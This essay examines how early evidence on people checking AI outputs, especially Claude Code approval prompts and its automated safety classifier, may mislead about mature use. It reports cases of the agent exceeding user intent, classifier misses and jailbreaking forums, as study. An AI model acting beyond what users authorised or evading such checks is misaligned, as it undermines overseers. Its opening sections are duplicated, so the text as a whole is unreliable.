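# Why early deployment evidence may mislead about how mature AI gets used

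## What early evidence is and why it might not last

Early deployment evidence is data on how people use a tool, gathered while the tool is new or while its users are new to it. Much of the research on how people check, trust and supervise AI systems relies on such data. Employers, buyers and regulators usually want to know about mature use, which is how people use a tool once it has become ordinary, widespread and built into routines.

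The gap between early and later use matters when people base plans on early findings. Suppose researchers watch nurses during the first two months of using an AI system that summarizes patient records, and find that the nurses check most summaries against the records. The hospital might then rely on those checks in a five-year safety plan, but the finding could be accurate for those two months and wrong for the third year. Lawmakers have made a similar assumption. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. Naito points out in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) that such provisions presuppose that reviewers remain able to scrutinize what they approve.

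### Trust, reliance and verification

Oversight means watching what an AI system does and being able to stop or correct it. Verification is narrower and means checking an output or action against something other than the AI's own statements before acting on it. Reliance means acting on what the AI produces, whether or not the user claims to trust it. The catch rate is the share of errors, real or planted by researchers, that the user notices and stops.

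Verification and reliance need not rise and fall with trust, though people often talk as if they do. Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give his daughter. He thinks the answer is probably right but still reads the dosing table on the box, as he always does. A month later, he trusts the chatbot less because it gave him wrong information about a bus timetable. But it is two in the morning and the box is in the recycling, so he gives the dose the chatbot names. He now relies on the chatbot entirely and has stopped checking its answer, even though he trusts it less than before.

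In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, with many other factors affecting whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average.

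*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users. About 67% said they double-check information before acting on it, 37% said they generally trust the answers, and the correlation between the two was .01. This is weak evidence that trust and checking are unrelated, because each measure rests on one self-reported question and most respondents were young students. When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation moved to −.12, with a confidence interval reaching −.28, so people who trust the answers more may still check them somewhat less.

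People can also rely heavily on AI that they don't trust much. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, a 2026 study, found that students considered human teaching staff more credible but still went to the AI, because it was available at any hour and nobody would see their mistakes. Among software developers, use has risen while trust has fallen, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The news site The Decoder reports that the share of surveyed developers using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share trusting the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%. Surveys of trust, whether early or late, are therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much people check AI output.

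### What can change between the study and mature use

External validity is the extent to which a result holds in other circumstances. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard list of what may vary (persons, settings, treatments and outcomes) and advises researchers to treat a single study as informative about one specific configuration. Over time, persons can vary in two ways, because new people arrive and the people already there change. Settings and treatments can also change, so a finding can go out of date in four ways, leaving aside outcomes, which depend on what the researchers chose to measure.

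One reason early evidence might not last is that the users change. People who adopt a tool early differ from those who receive it later because their employer bought it. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), an interview study of AI assistants, reports that its sample was small and all male, and that it excluded everyone who had returned the device or cancelled the subscription. Its interviews also covered only the first encounter.

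A user's behavior may change with tenure, meaning how long, or over how many sessions, they have used the tool. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's behalf. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from The Decoder, reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. Possible reasons include fading attention and justified confidence.

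The tool's error rate, speed and defaults (the settings it uses unless someone changes them) can also shift within months, as can the tasks people give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its plans instead sent each action to an automated classifier, which blocks the risky ones. Measurements of how carefully people read the approval prompts still apply to people who get them, but many users no longer do.

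The setting also changes, including workload, workplace norms and the rules an institution imposes. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. After promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less valid, even though the examiners have more experience. Slower changes also occur as people fit a tool into their routines and come to notice it mainly when it fails.

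Researchers disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, describes the problem as one of temporal validity, which is external validity where the target setting lies in the future. Researchers can usually adjust for differences between places by measuring the relevant variables in both, but they cannot adjust for a variable that does not exist yet. His example is government censorship, which reliably produced favorable media until enough people carried phones with cameras and internet access. No earlier study could have included smartphones as a factor. Munger concludes that where the object of study changes quickly, as online behavior does, knowledge may decay faster than researchers accumulate it. A reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, says his conclusions may be too pessimistic for research in practice.

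The change of default in Claude Code is close to Munger's kind of case, because a study of approval prompts contains no information on how people behave without them. The effects of a rise in workload are much easier to study, because researchers can vary workload now and see what happens.

### Counting the errors that get through

What people usually want to know about oversight is how much harm slips past it. A simple identity breaks that quantity into parts:

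**harmful errors that get through = number of uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

The number of uses counts the outputs or actions in a given period. The error rate is the share of them with a mistake that would do harm if nobody stopped it. The last factor is the share of those mistakes that nobody stops. Naito writes the product of the three as Vp(1 − d). Factories make a similar calculation, and the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives formulas for the fraction of defective goods that remains after inspection. The identity holds as long as all three terms refer to the same errors, but the result can be wrong when someone takes one term from a study and assumes the others.

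In a hypothetical law firm, staff use a drafting tool 1,000 times a month. If 5% of drafts contain a harmful error and staff catch 60% of those errors, 20 of the 50 errors get through each month. Two years later, only 1% of drafts contain a harmful error, but staff use the tool 10,000 times a month. Of the resulting 100 errors, 40 get through if staff still catch 60%, and 80 get through if they now catch only 20%.

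The firm might not notice because, as Naito observes, institutions see only the errors somebody detects (Vpd in his notation). In the example, detected errors fall from 30 a month to 20 while the errors that get through quadruple, so a partner reading the monthly tally could reasonably conclude that things were improving.

A short study rarely measures more than one of the three terms. Experiments with planted errors, harmless mistakes inserted to see whether people catch them, come closest to measuring a real catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment gives no error rate, since the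 experimenters decided how many errors there would be, and it did not measure volume. Anthropic also reported the result while announcing the replacement for manual approval. The testers were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so I would not apply the 13.6% to an engineer guarding her own database.

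## What early evidence is and why it might not last

Early deployment evidence is data on how people use a tool while it is new or while they are new to it. Much of the research on how people check, trust and supervise AI systems uses such data. Employers, buyers and regulators usually want to know about mature use, which is how people use a tool once it has become ordinary, widespread and built into routines.

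The difference between early and later use matters when people base plans on early findings. Suppose researchers study nurses during their first two months with an AI system that summarizes patient records, and find that the nurses check most summaries against the record. The hospital might then count on that checking in a safety plan that stays in place for five years, though by the third year the nurses may no longer check most summaries. Laws can rely on a similar assumption. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect and address anomalies. As Naito points out in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), such provisions presuppose that reviewers remain able to scrutinize what they approve.

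### Trust, reliance and verification

Oversight means watching what an AI system does and being able to stop or correct it. Verification is narrower and means checking an output or action against something other than the AI's own statements before acting on it. Reliance means acting on what the AI produces, whether or not the person says they trust it. The catch rate is the share of errors, real or planted by researchers, that the person notices and stops.

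Verification and reliance do not always follow from trust. Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give his daughter. He thinks the answer is probably right, but checks the dosing table on the box out of habit. A month later, the chatbot has misled him about a bus timetable and he trusts it less. But when his daughter needs medicine at two in the morning, he has already recycled the box, so he gives the dose the chatbot names without checking it, relying on the chatbot entirely.

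*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, with many other factors affecting whether trust leads to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on the correlation between the two and found that, across people, it was on average quite low.

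*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users. About 67% said they double-check information before acting on it, 37% said they generally trust the answers, and the correlation between the two was .01. This is only limited evidence that trust and checking are unrelated, because each measure rests on one self-reported question and most respondents were young students. When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation moved to −.12, with a confidence interval reaching −.28, so people who trust chatbots more may still be somewhat less likely to check.

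People can also rely heavily on AI that they don't trust much. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students found human teaching staff more credible but still went to the AI, because it was available at any hour and nobody would see their mistakes. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that software developers' use of AI has risen while their trust in it has fallen. According to the news site The Decoder, the share of those surveyed who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%. A survey of trust, early or late, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much people check the AI's work.

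### What can change between the study and mature use

External validity is whether a result holds in other circumstances. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows the standard list of what may vary, which is persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, and advises researchers to treat a single study as informative about one specific configuration. A finding can go out of date in four ways: new people arrive, the people already there change, the setting changes, or the treatment changes. Outcomes are left out here because they depend on what the researchers chose to measure.

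People who take up a tool early are unlikely to resemble those who later receive it because their employer bought it. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), an interview study of AI assistants, acknowledges that its sample was small and all male, and that it left out everyone who had returned the device or cancelled the subscription. The interviews also covered only the first encounter with the assistant.

People may use a tool differently as they gain experience with it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more autonomy. This may be because experienced users pay less attention to what the program does, or because they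 have good reason to trust it.

The tool can also change within months, including its error rate, its speed, the tasks people give it and its defaults (the settings it uses unless someone changes them). Claude Code's original default was to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, new sessions on several plans would instead send each action to an automated classifier, which blocks the risky ones. Measurements of how carefully people read approval prompts still apply to people who get the prompts, but many users no longer get them.

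The setting also changes, including workload, workplace norms and institutional rules. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. Although these examiners are doing the same job with more experience, they then search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. The setting also changes gradually as people fit a tool into their routines, until they notice it mainly when it fails.

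Researchers disagree about how far such changes undermine old findings. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) describes the problem as one of temporal validity, which is external validity where the target setting lies in the future. Researchers can often adjust for differences between places by measuring the relevant variables in both, but they cannot adjust for a variable that does not exist yet. In Munger's example, government censorship produced a favorable media environment until enough people had camera phones and internet access. Earlier studies could not have included smartphones as a factor. He concludes that where the object of study changes quickly, as online behavior does, knowledge may decay faster than academics accumulate it. A reply, *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, argues that his conclusions may be too pessimistic as they relate to practice in the field.

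The new default in Claude Code is close to the kind of case Munger describes, because a study of approval prompts gives little information about how people behave without them. The effect of a rise in workload is easier to study, since researchers can vary workload now and see what happens.

### Counting the errors that get through

What people usually want to know about oversight is how much harm slips past it. A simple identity breaks that quantity into parts:

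harmful errors that get through = number of uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The number of uses is the number of outputs or actions in a given period. The error rate is the share of them containing a mistake that would do harm if nobody stopped it. The last factor is the share of those mistakes that nobody stops. Naito writes the same product as Vp(1 − d). Factories use a similar calculation, and the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, explains how to calculate the fraction of defective goods that remains after inspection. The identity always holds if all three terms refer to the same errors, but the result can be wrong when someone takes one term from a study and assumes the others.

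Suppose a law firm's staff use a drafting tool 1,000 times a month. If 5% of drafts contain a harmful error and staff catch 60% of those, then 50 errors arise and 20 get through. Two years later, only 1% of drafts contain a harmful error, but the firm uses the tool 10,000 times a month, so 100 errors arise. If staff still catch 60%, 40 get through. If the catch rate has fallen to 20%, 80 get through.

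The firm might not notice the problem because, as Naito observes, institutions see only the errors somebody detects (Vpd in the same notation). In the example, detected errors fall from 30 a month to 20 while the errors that get through quadruple, so a partner reading the monthly tally could reasonably conclude that things were improving.

A short study seldom measures more than one of the three terms. Experiments that plant harmless errors to see whether people catch them come closest to measuring a real catch rate. Anthropic ran one with 1,053 paid testers before it replaced manual approval as the default. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This design sets the error rate in advance and doesn't measure volume. The testers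 were also working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding her own database might do much better than 13.6%. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval.

Logs of real conversations have the opposite strengths. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. When users replied to a checkable claim, 28.7% of the replies visibly questioned or disputed it. The logs do not record whether the chatbot was wrong, so we can't calculate a catch rate from them. A user who looked the claim up in another window may leave no trace, while typing "Are you sure?" counts as checking even though the user is only asking the same AI again. A survey like Pyae's measures none of the three terms directly.

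People who apply a study later tend to assume that whatever it didn't measure has stayed the same. Volume of use is the easiest change to forget, and for coding tools it has been growing fast. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects with coding agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. The mix of errors can shift too. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal work, separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can check a citation by looking it up, but has to redo the research to find a missing precedent. If a better tool fabricates less but omits as much as before, its users will catch a smaller share of its errors even if they check just as carefully.

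### When checking less is a mistake

The share of errors a worker catches can also depend on how often the tool makes them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who knows the tool's error rate and checks only as long as checking saves time on average. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. Checking then saves time only while more than about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. At an error rate of 10%, the worker checks for about 12 minutes and catches roughly 92% of errors. At 2%, the worker checks for about 4 minutes and catches 58%. In both cases about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, so the lower catch rate doesn't mean the work is worse.

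The model assumes that users know the tool's error rate, but real users rarely do. In the same model, a worker who believes the tool is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes a draft compared with one who knows the true rate, but lets through ten times as many errors. This holds as long as the true rate is high enough that both workers still check something. Learning the true rate also takes a lot of checking. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited drafts without a single error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold, and a worker who has stopped checking won't collect that evidence.

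Less checking is therefore not enough to show *complacency*, which means checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that turning attention from a highly reliable system to one's own tasks may be rational. *Automation bias* means accepting an automated system's advice when other available information shows it is wrong; Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define it similarly in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. A nurse who never opens the patient record is complacent, while one who sees that the record contradicts the summary and still follows the summary shows automation bias. *Calibrated trust* matches the system's actual reliability, and Lee and See call the two ways of missing it overtrust and distrust. Trust that was well calibrated to last year's version of a system may be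 overtrust or distrust of the current one.

### Which way early evidence errs

Early users may be unusually careful. The tool is unfamiliar to them, they have heard that it makes things up, and in a study they often know that someone is watching. If their wariness is a novelty effect, meaning that it comes from the tool being new and fades with use, the rate at which they catch errors early on will overstate the rate once they are used to the tool.

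There is evidence for the reverse. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people using AI to answer questions about what is in front of them, cites earlier reports that users of such assistants trusted them highly at first and accepted answers without checking, before they had learned the common errors. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 participants said after a short session with a literature-review tool that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. They were stating what they intended to do, and some might have changed their minds after seeing a bad summary.

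New users also experiment. They give the tool tasks it cannot do and word their requests badly, so they run into more errors than they will once they know its limits. This makes early use look more dangerous than mature use will be, whereas wariness makes it look safer. If both happen in the same group, the number of uncaught errors may look normal even though the error rate and the share of errors users catch are both far from their eventual levels.

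## Stating exactly what an early finding shows

Early users may be more careful than later ones or less careful, so there is no standard correction to apply to an early finding. What a reader can do is write the finding out in full. "Experienced users let coding agents run without asking" is easy to quote, but it leaves out most of what anyone would need to judge whether it will last. A full statement covers seven items:

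- **Population:** whom the researchers observed, and how those people came to be in the data.
- **Tool version:** which model and which release of the product they used.
- **Default:** what the product did unless they changed a setting.
- **Tenure:** how long, or over how many sessions, they had used it.
- **Task:** what they were using it for.
- **Measure:** what the researchers counted, and out of what total.
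- **Dates:** when the researchers collected the data.

The reader then marks the items that will probably differ in the setting they care about. A marked item doesn't refute the finding, but anyone applying the finding to that setting needs a reason to think the difference won't matter.

Research on how people approve coding agents' actions is a good case to practice on, because the main product studied changed soon after the first large study.

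### The February 2026 study in full

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own logs. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code carry out every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

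| Item | In the February study | Likely to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025 | Yes; the user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026 |
| Tool version | Releases and models of late 2025 and early 2026 | Yes, within months |
| Default | The user approves each action | Yes; Anthropic replaced it in August 2026 |
| Tenure | Up to 750 sessions and beyond, but five months at most | Yes; some users will eventually have years of experience |
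| Task | Overwhelmingly software engineering | Yes, if agents spread to other work |
| Measure | Share of sessions with full auto-approval; share of turns the user interrupted | The definitions can stay the same, but what they indicate depends on the default |
| Dates | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No, but the older they are, the more the other items will have changed |

Anthropic published the study on February 18, so nobody in these two comparisons had used the product for more than about five months. A person had to average about five sessions a day, weekends included, to reach 750 in that time. The headline's "experienced users" were therefore very heavy users in their first half-year, and they may have differed from occasional users from the beginning.

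The full finding covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Recent sign-ups who had already run 750 sessions, mostly for software work, turned approval off in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for those who had run fewer than 50. This wording is clumsier than the headline but much harder to misapply. A hospital, for instance, could learn almost nothing from the finding about how its doctors will supervise an agent in their third year of using it.

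### Had experienced users stopped supervising?

Anthropic described a change in oversight strategy as users gain experience. It said that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. It also concluded that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

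Anthropic notes several limits on this reading of its study. The default required approval, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the setting to suit them. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person. Software is also unusually easy to supervise from a distance, since people can test, compare and review it before release. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower or to take a different form where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The data also cover only one company's product over a few months.

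Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 19% came from users who had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. The rate per turn also depends on how many actions a turn contains. If experienced users' turns contain almost twice as many actions, their 9% rate may mean no more interruptions per action than the 5% rate did.

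Both published curves are averages over all sessions, so they don't show whether the people who interrupt are the same people who turned approval off. Suppose sessions are equally long, and users never interrupt the 40% that run on auto-approval but interrupt 15% of turns in the rest. The average would still be 9%, and both curves would look the same as they do now, even though the auto-approved sessions had no supervision.

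The rise also seems larger or smaller depending on who describes it. Anthropic wrote in a heading that experienced users "interrupt more often", while The Decoder reported that they don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit a rate that nearly doubles but stays below one turn in ten.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside evidence, from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over the months of data. This is compatible with Anthropic's rising curve, because the overall rate can stay stable from month to month even if each person interrupts more with experience. The same developers also pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, usually by typing a correction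 or reporting a failure once the agent had finished, so counting only interruptions would miss most of their corrections. They are also early adopters who chose to make their work public, so they may be more attentive than most users.

A survey gives less support to the idea that people who approve fewer actions compensate by supervising in other ways. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. However, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. These habits are self-reported, and respondents may overstate how much they watch.

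Wu and colleagues also show why a finding should state which task it covers. About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of those, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or connecting to an outside service, without looking closely, compared with 67% of the less careful reviewers. The difference was not statistically significant. A finding that developers read AI-written code carefully would therefore be a poor guide to how carefully the same developers read approval prompts, even in the same week.

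### Why a 97% approval rate says little about attention

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and suggested that many of them click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it. Let *q* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the catch rate, and *f* the share of safe requests that users refuse for some other reason, for example because they have changed their minds. Then:

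**share of requests refused = q × d + (1 − q) × f**

Suppose that two users each review 1,000 requests, one of which is dangerous, and each approves 97% of them. If the first user refuses the dangerous request and 29 safe ones, that user's catch rate, the share of dangerous requests refused, is 100%. If the second user refuses 30 safe requests and approves the dangerous one, that user's catch rate is zero. The approval rate limits the catch rate only when dangerous requests outnumber refusals. If 10% of requests were dangerous, someone who refused 3% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

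Dangerous requests are probably much rarer than that. Anthropic says most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the automated check, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. One session can contain dozens of actions, and some of the blocks were presumably false alarms. If dangerous requests are that rare, even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly everything.

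The August report also compares prompts with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval before starting work. This is good evidence that people don't accept whatever Claude shows them. It is weaker evidence that they read plans more carefully than prompts, because a plan gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a sound plan because she prefers another design, but she will seldom have an opinion about a command that lists the files in a folder. Nobody recorded how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans users approved.

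The 93% approval rate that Anthropic reported in March and the 97% from August describe different requests and partly different people, so the rise does not show that users were paying less attention. That spring Anthropic stopped Claude Code from asking for permission to run certain commands that only read files. In June it began asking before it wrote files that can run code (Anthropic, 2026). Users also changed which prompts they saw. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands through without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

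### What the planted command measured

To measure a catch rate, someone has to know which requests were dangerous, as the experimenters did in Anthropic's test with paid testers. Testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but their catch rate fell during the session, from about 17% for commands that appeared early to about 5% for those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check caught 89%, regardless of session length.

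The fall happened within one sitting, so it doesn't show what happens over months. A tester who was down to 5% by late afternoon might be back at 17% the next morning. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is also between different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, those who got past 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start. Repetition may well reduce attention, but this comparison does not isolate its effect.

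Several features of the experiment make it hard to apply the 13.6% figure to ordinary work, and they don't all bias it in the same direction. The testers had no project of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, whereas harmful commands in real work often don't look dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with AI agents and found 31 in which the approval prompt did not tell the user what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so a user can read the prompt attentively and still approve something harmful.

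As the programmer Simon Willison points out, a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, which isn't permission to overwrite the project's history. A developer knows what she meant by such a request. The testers in the experiment didn't have that knowledge, and they had little need for it when a command was clearly dangerous. Anthropic wrote at the time that the check is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action.

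The August figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a person adds to the check. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Testers caught only about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, so they were a poor backup in this setting. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six cases.

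Anthropic sells the product and had a commercial interest in the new default. Fewer prompts let the agent work for longer, and the company reports that business customers using the automated check ship about 25% more code changes. Its accounts of user behavior were also reassuring both times. In February, when many experienced users were switching approvals off, it emphasized that they were still supervising. It was about to remove most approvals for everyone in August, when it emphasized that people were not reading them. Both accounts can be true, since one concerns interruptions and the other concerns prompts. I think the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for the company's interest alone to explain, but its exact size depends on testers and commands that Anthropic's vendor and researchers selected.

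For one comparison in the August report, Anthropic took real work sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This measure is closer to what an employer wants to know than any count of clicks. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their habits or in how risky their work was. Neither percentage is the rate of harm in ordinary use, because the comparison includes only flagged sessions.

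### After the default changed

The default recorded in the February study was out of date less than six months later. The August change covered only some plans at first, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists the automated check as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan. A user's guide by timwei (2026), *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, dates that extension to a September 25 update. On October 22 Anthropic announced that the check would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Release notes* for those apps list no further change to the default in November.

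The February percentages are still accurate for the people and months they describe, but rerunning the same analysis would not update them. Under the old default, users had to choose to let Claude act without asking, so a rising share of such sessions could plausibly indicate growing trust. Now Claude acts without asking by default. Also, nobody reviewed Claude's actions under full auto-approval, whereas the classifier now reviews many of them.

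The group of people who still see prompts has also changed. Some had already set manual approval as their default and kept it. Others see prompts because Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Requests that follow a string of blocks are probably riskier than the routine ones that produced the 97% figure. If the approval rate fell next year, the only reason might be that more of the remaining requests deserved refusal.

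The change did not reach every session on the announced date. Anthropic's *Changelog* records a later fix for new installations of Claude Code, which had been opening in manual mode on first launch, even on accounts where the automated check was the default. A researcher who sorted sessions by the announced date would have put some of these first sessions in the wrong group, and first sessions matter most in a study of how behavior changes with experience.

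Suppose a bank planned around the old default. It read the February study in March and assumed that new staff would approve at least some of the agent's actions in about 80% of their sessions. By October, new staff would start with the automated check unless an administrator had chosen otherwise. The bank might be safer, if the August experiment is a fair guide, but most of the human approvals in its plan would be gone. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the evidence on how well people do this still matters for those changes.

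The new default also offers a way to test Anthropic's explanation of the interruption figures. If new users rarely interrupted because they were approving each action beforehand, new users who start without those approvals should interrupt in more than 5% of turns. If they still interrupt in about 5%, the low rate probably had another cause, such as not yet knowing when to step in, and new users will have stopped approving each action without interrupting more often.

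## Who the early users were

Findings from a tool's first users apply to later users only if the two groups behave similarly. Research on how innovations spread gives several reasons to doubt that they will.

### How early adopters differ

*Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), by the sociologist Everett Rogers, gives the standard account of how innovations spread. It divides people into five groups by when they adopt an innovation: innovators (2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). According to Rogers, earlier adopters tend to have more education and money, and to cope better with uncertainty. The late majority are skeptical, and often adopt only after their colleagues have or when holding out puts them at a disadvantage.

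Each group is defined as a percentage of everyone who eventually adopts, so researchers can't reliably assign people to groups until adoption is over. The grouping also depends on what counts as adopting. According to Pew Research Center's *Adults under 50 are most likely to use chatbots* (2026), 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026. If every adult eventually does, those users already include nearly all of the early majority. But Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, found that only 19% of adults used AI at least six days a week in August, up from 8% in March. By that stricter measure, the early majority had barely begun to adopt, and a study of people who work with AI every day still covered mostly early users.

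Expertise probably matters most to how often users catch an AI's mistakes. A programmer who adopts a coding agent can usually read the code it writes, while a shop owner who later builds a website with the same agent may be unable to spot a security flaw. The effect of motivation is harder to predict. Enthusiasts may enjoy hunting for a tool's mistakes, or may forgive them because they want it to succeed. A reluctant user may distrust the tool and check everything, or may just want to finish the job.

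Many later users don't choose the tool. Rogers called this an authority decision, in which someone with power over a group adopts an innovation on its behalf. An employer buys licenses, a school adds a tutor to its homework site, or a phone maker switches on a summarizing feature in an update. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 60% read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11% read AI output without using a chatbot. Among adults who don't use chatbots, 60% cite lack of interest, according to The Next Web (2026). If these people become users, it will often be because someone else installed the tool.

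Some early users, by contrast, explored the tools' limits for fun. Heuser and Vulpius (2026), in *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’*, observed two Reddit forums, one for ChatGPT and one for the image generator Midjourney, early in generative AI's public breakthrough. They describe how members made the tools their own by jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to break its rules), roleplaying, and playing "what if". Members did this together and mostly without a practical purpose, and it helped them understand the technology.

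Someone who has spent evenings tricking a chatbot knows from experience how easily it goes wrong, but an office worker who finds the same chatbot in her email program may not. Heuser and Vulpius argue that this playful approach could influence how the wider public takes up AI, in which case some of that knowledge may reach later users secondhand. But an ethnography of play can't show whether forum members check a chatbot's answers when they matter, and people who post in such forums are probably more enthusiastic than most early users.

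Not all early users were enthusiasts. In *Who uses general-purpose AI?*, Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann surveyed 344 people who used ChatGPT in its first four months and sorted them into four types, only one of which was truly tech-savvy. The "naïve pragmatists" cared most about convenience and results, and trusted the tool in ways that could expose them to risk. The "cautious adopters" and "reserved explorers" were warier. Later users may therefore belong to much the same types, but in different proportions.

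### How the user population has changed

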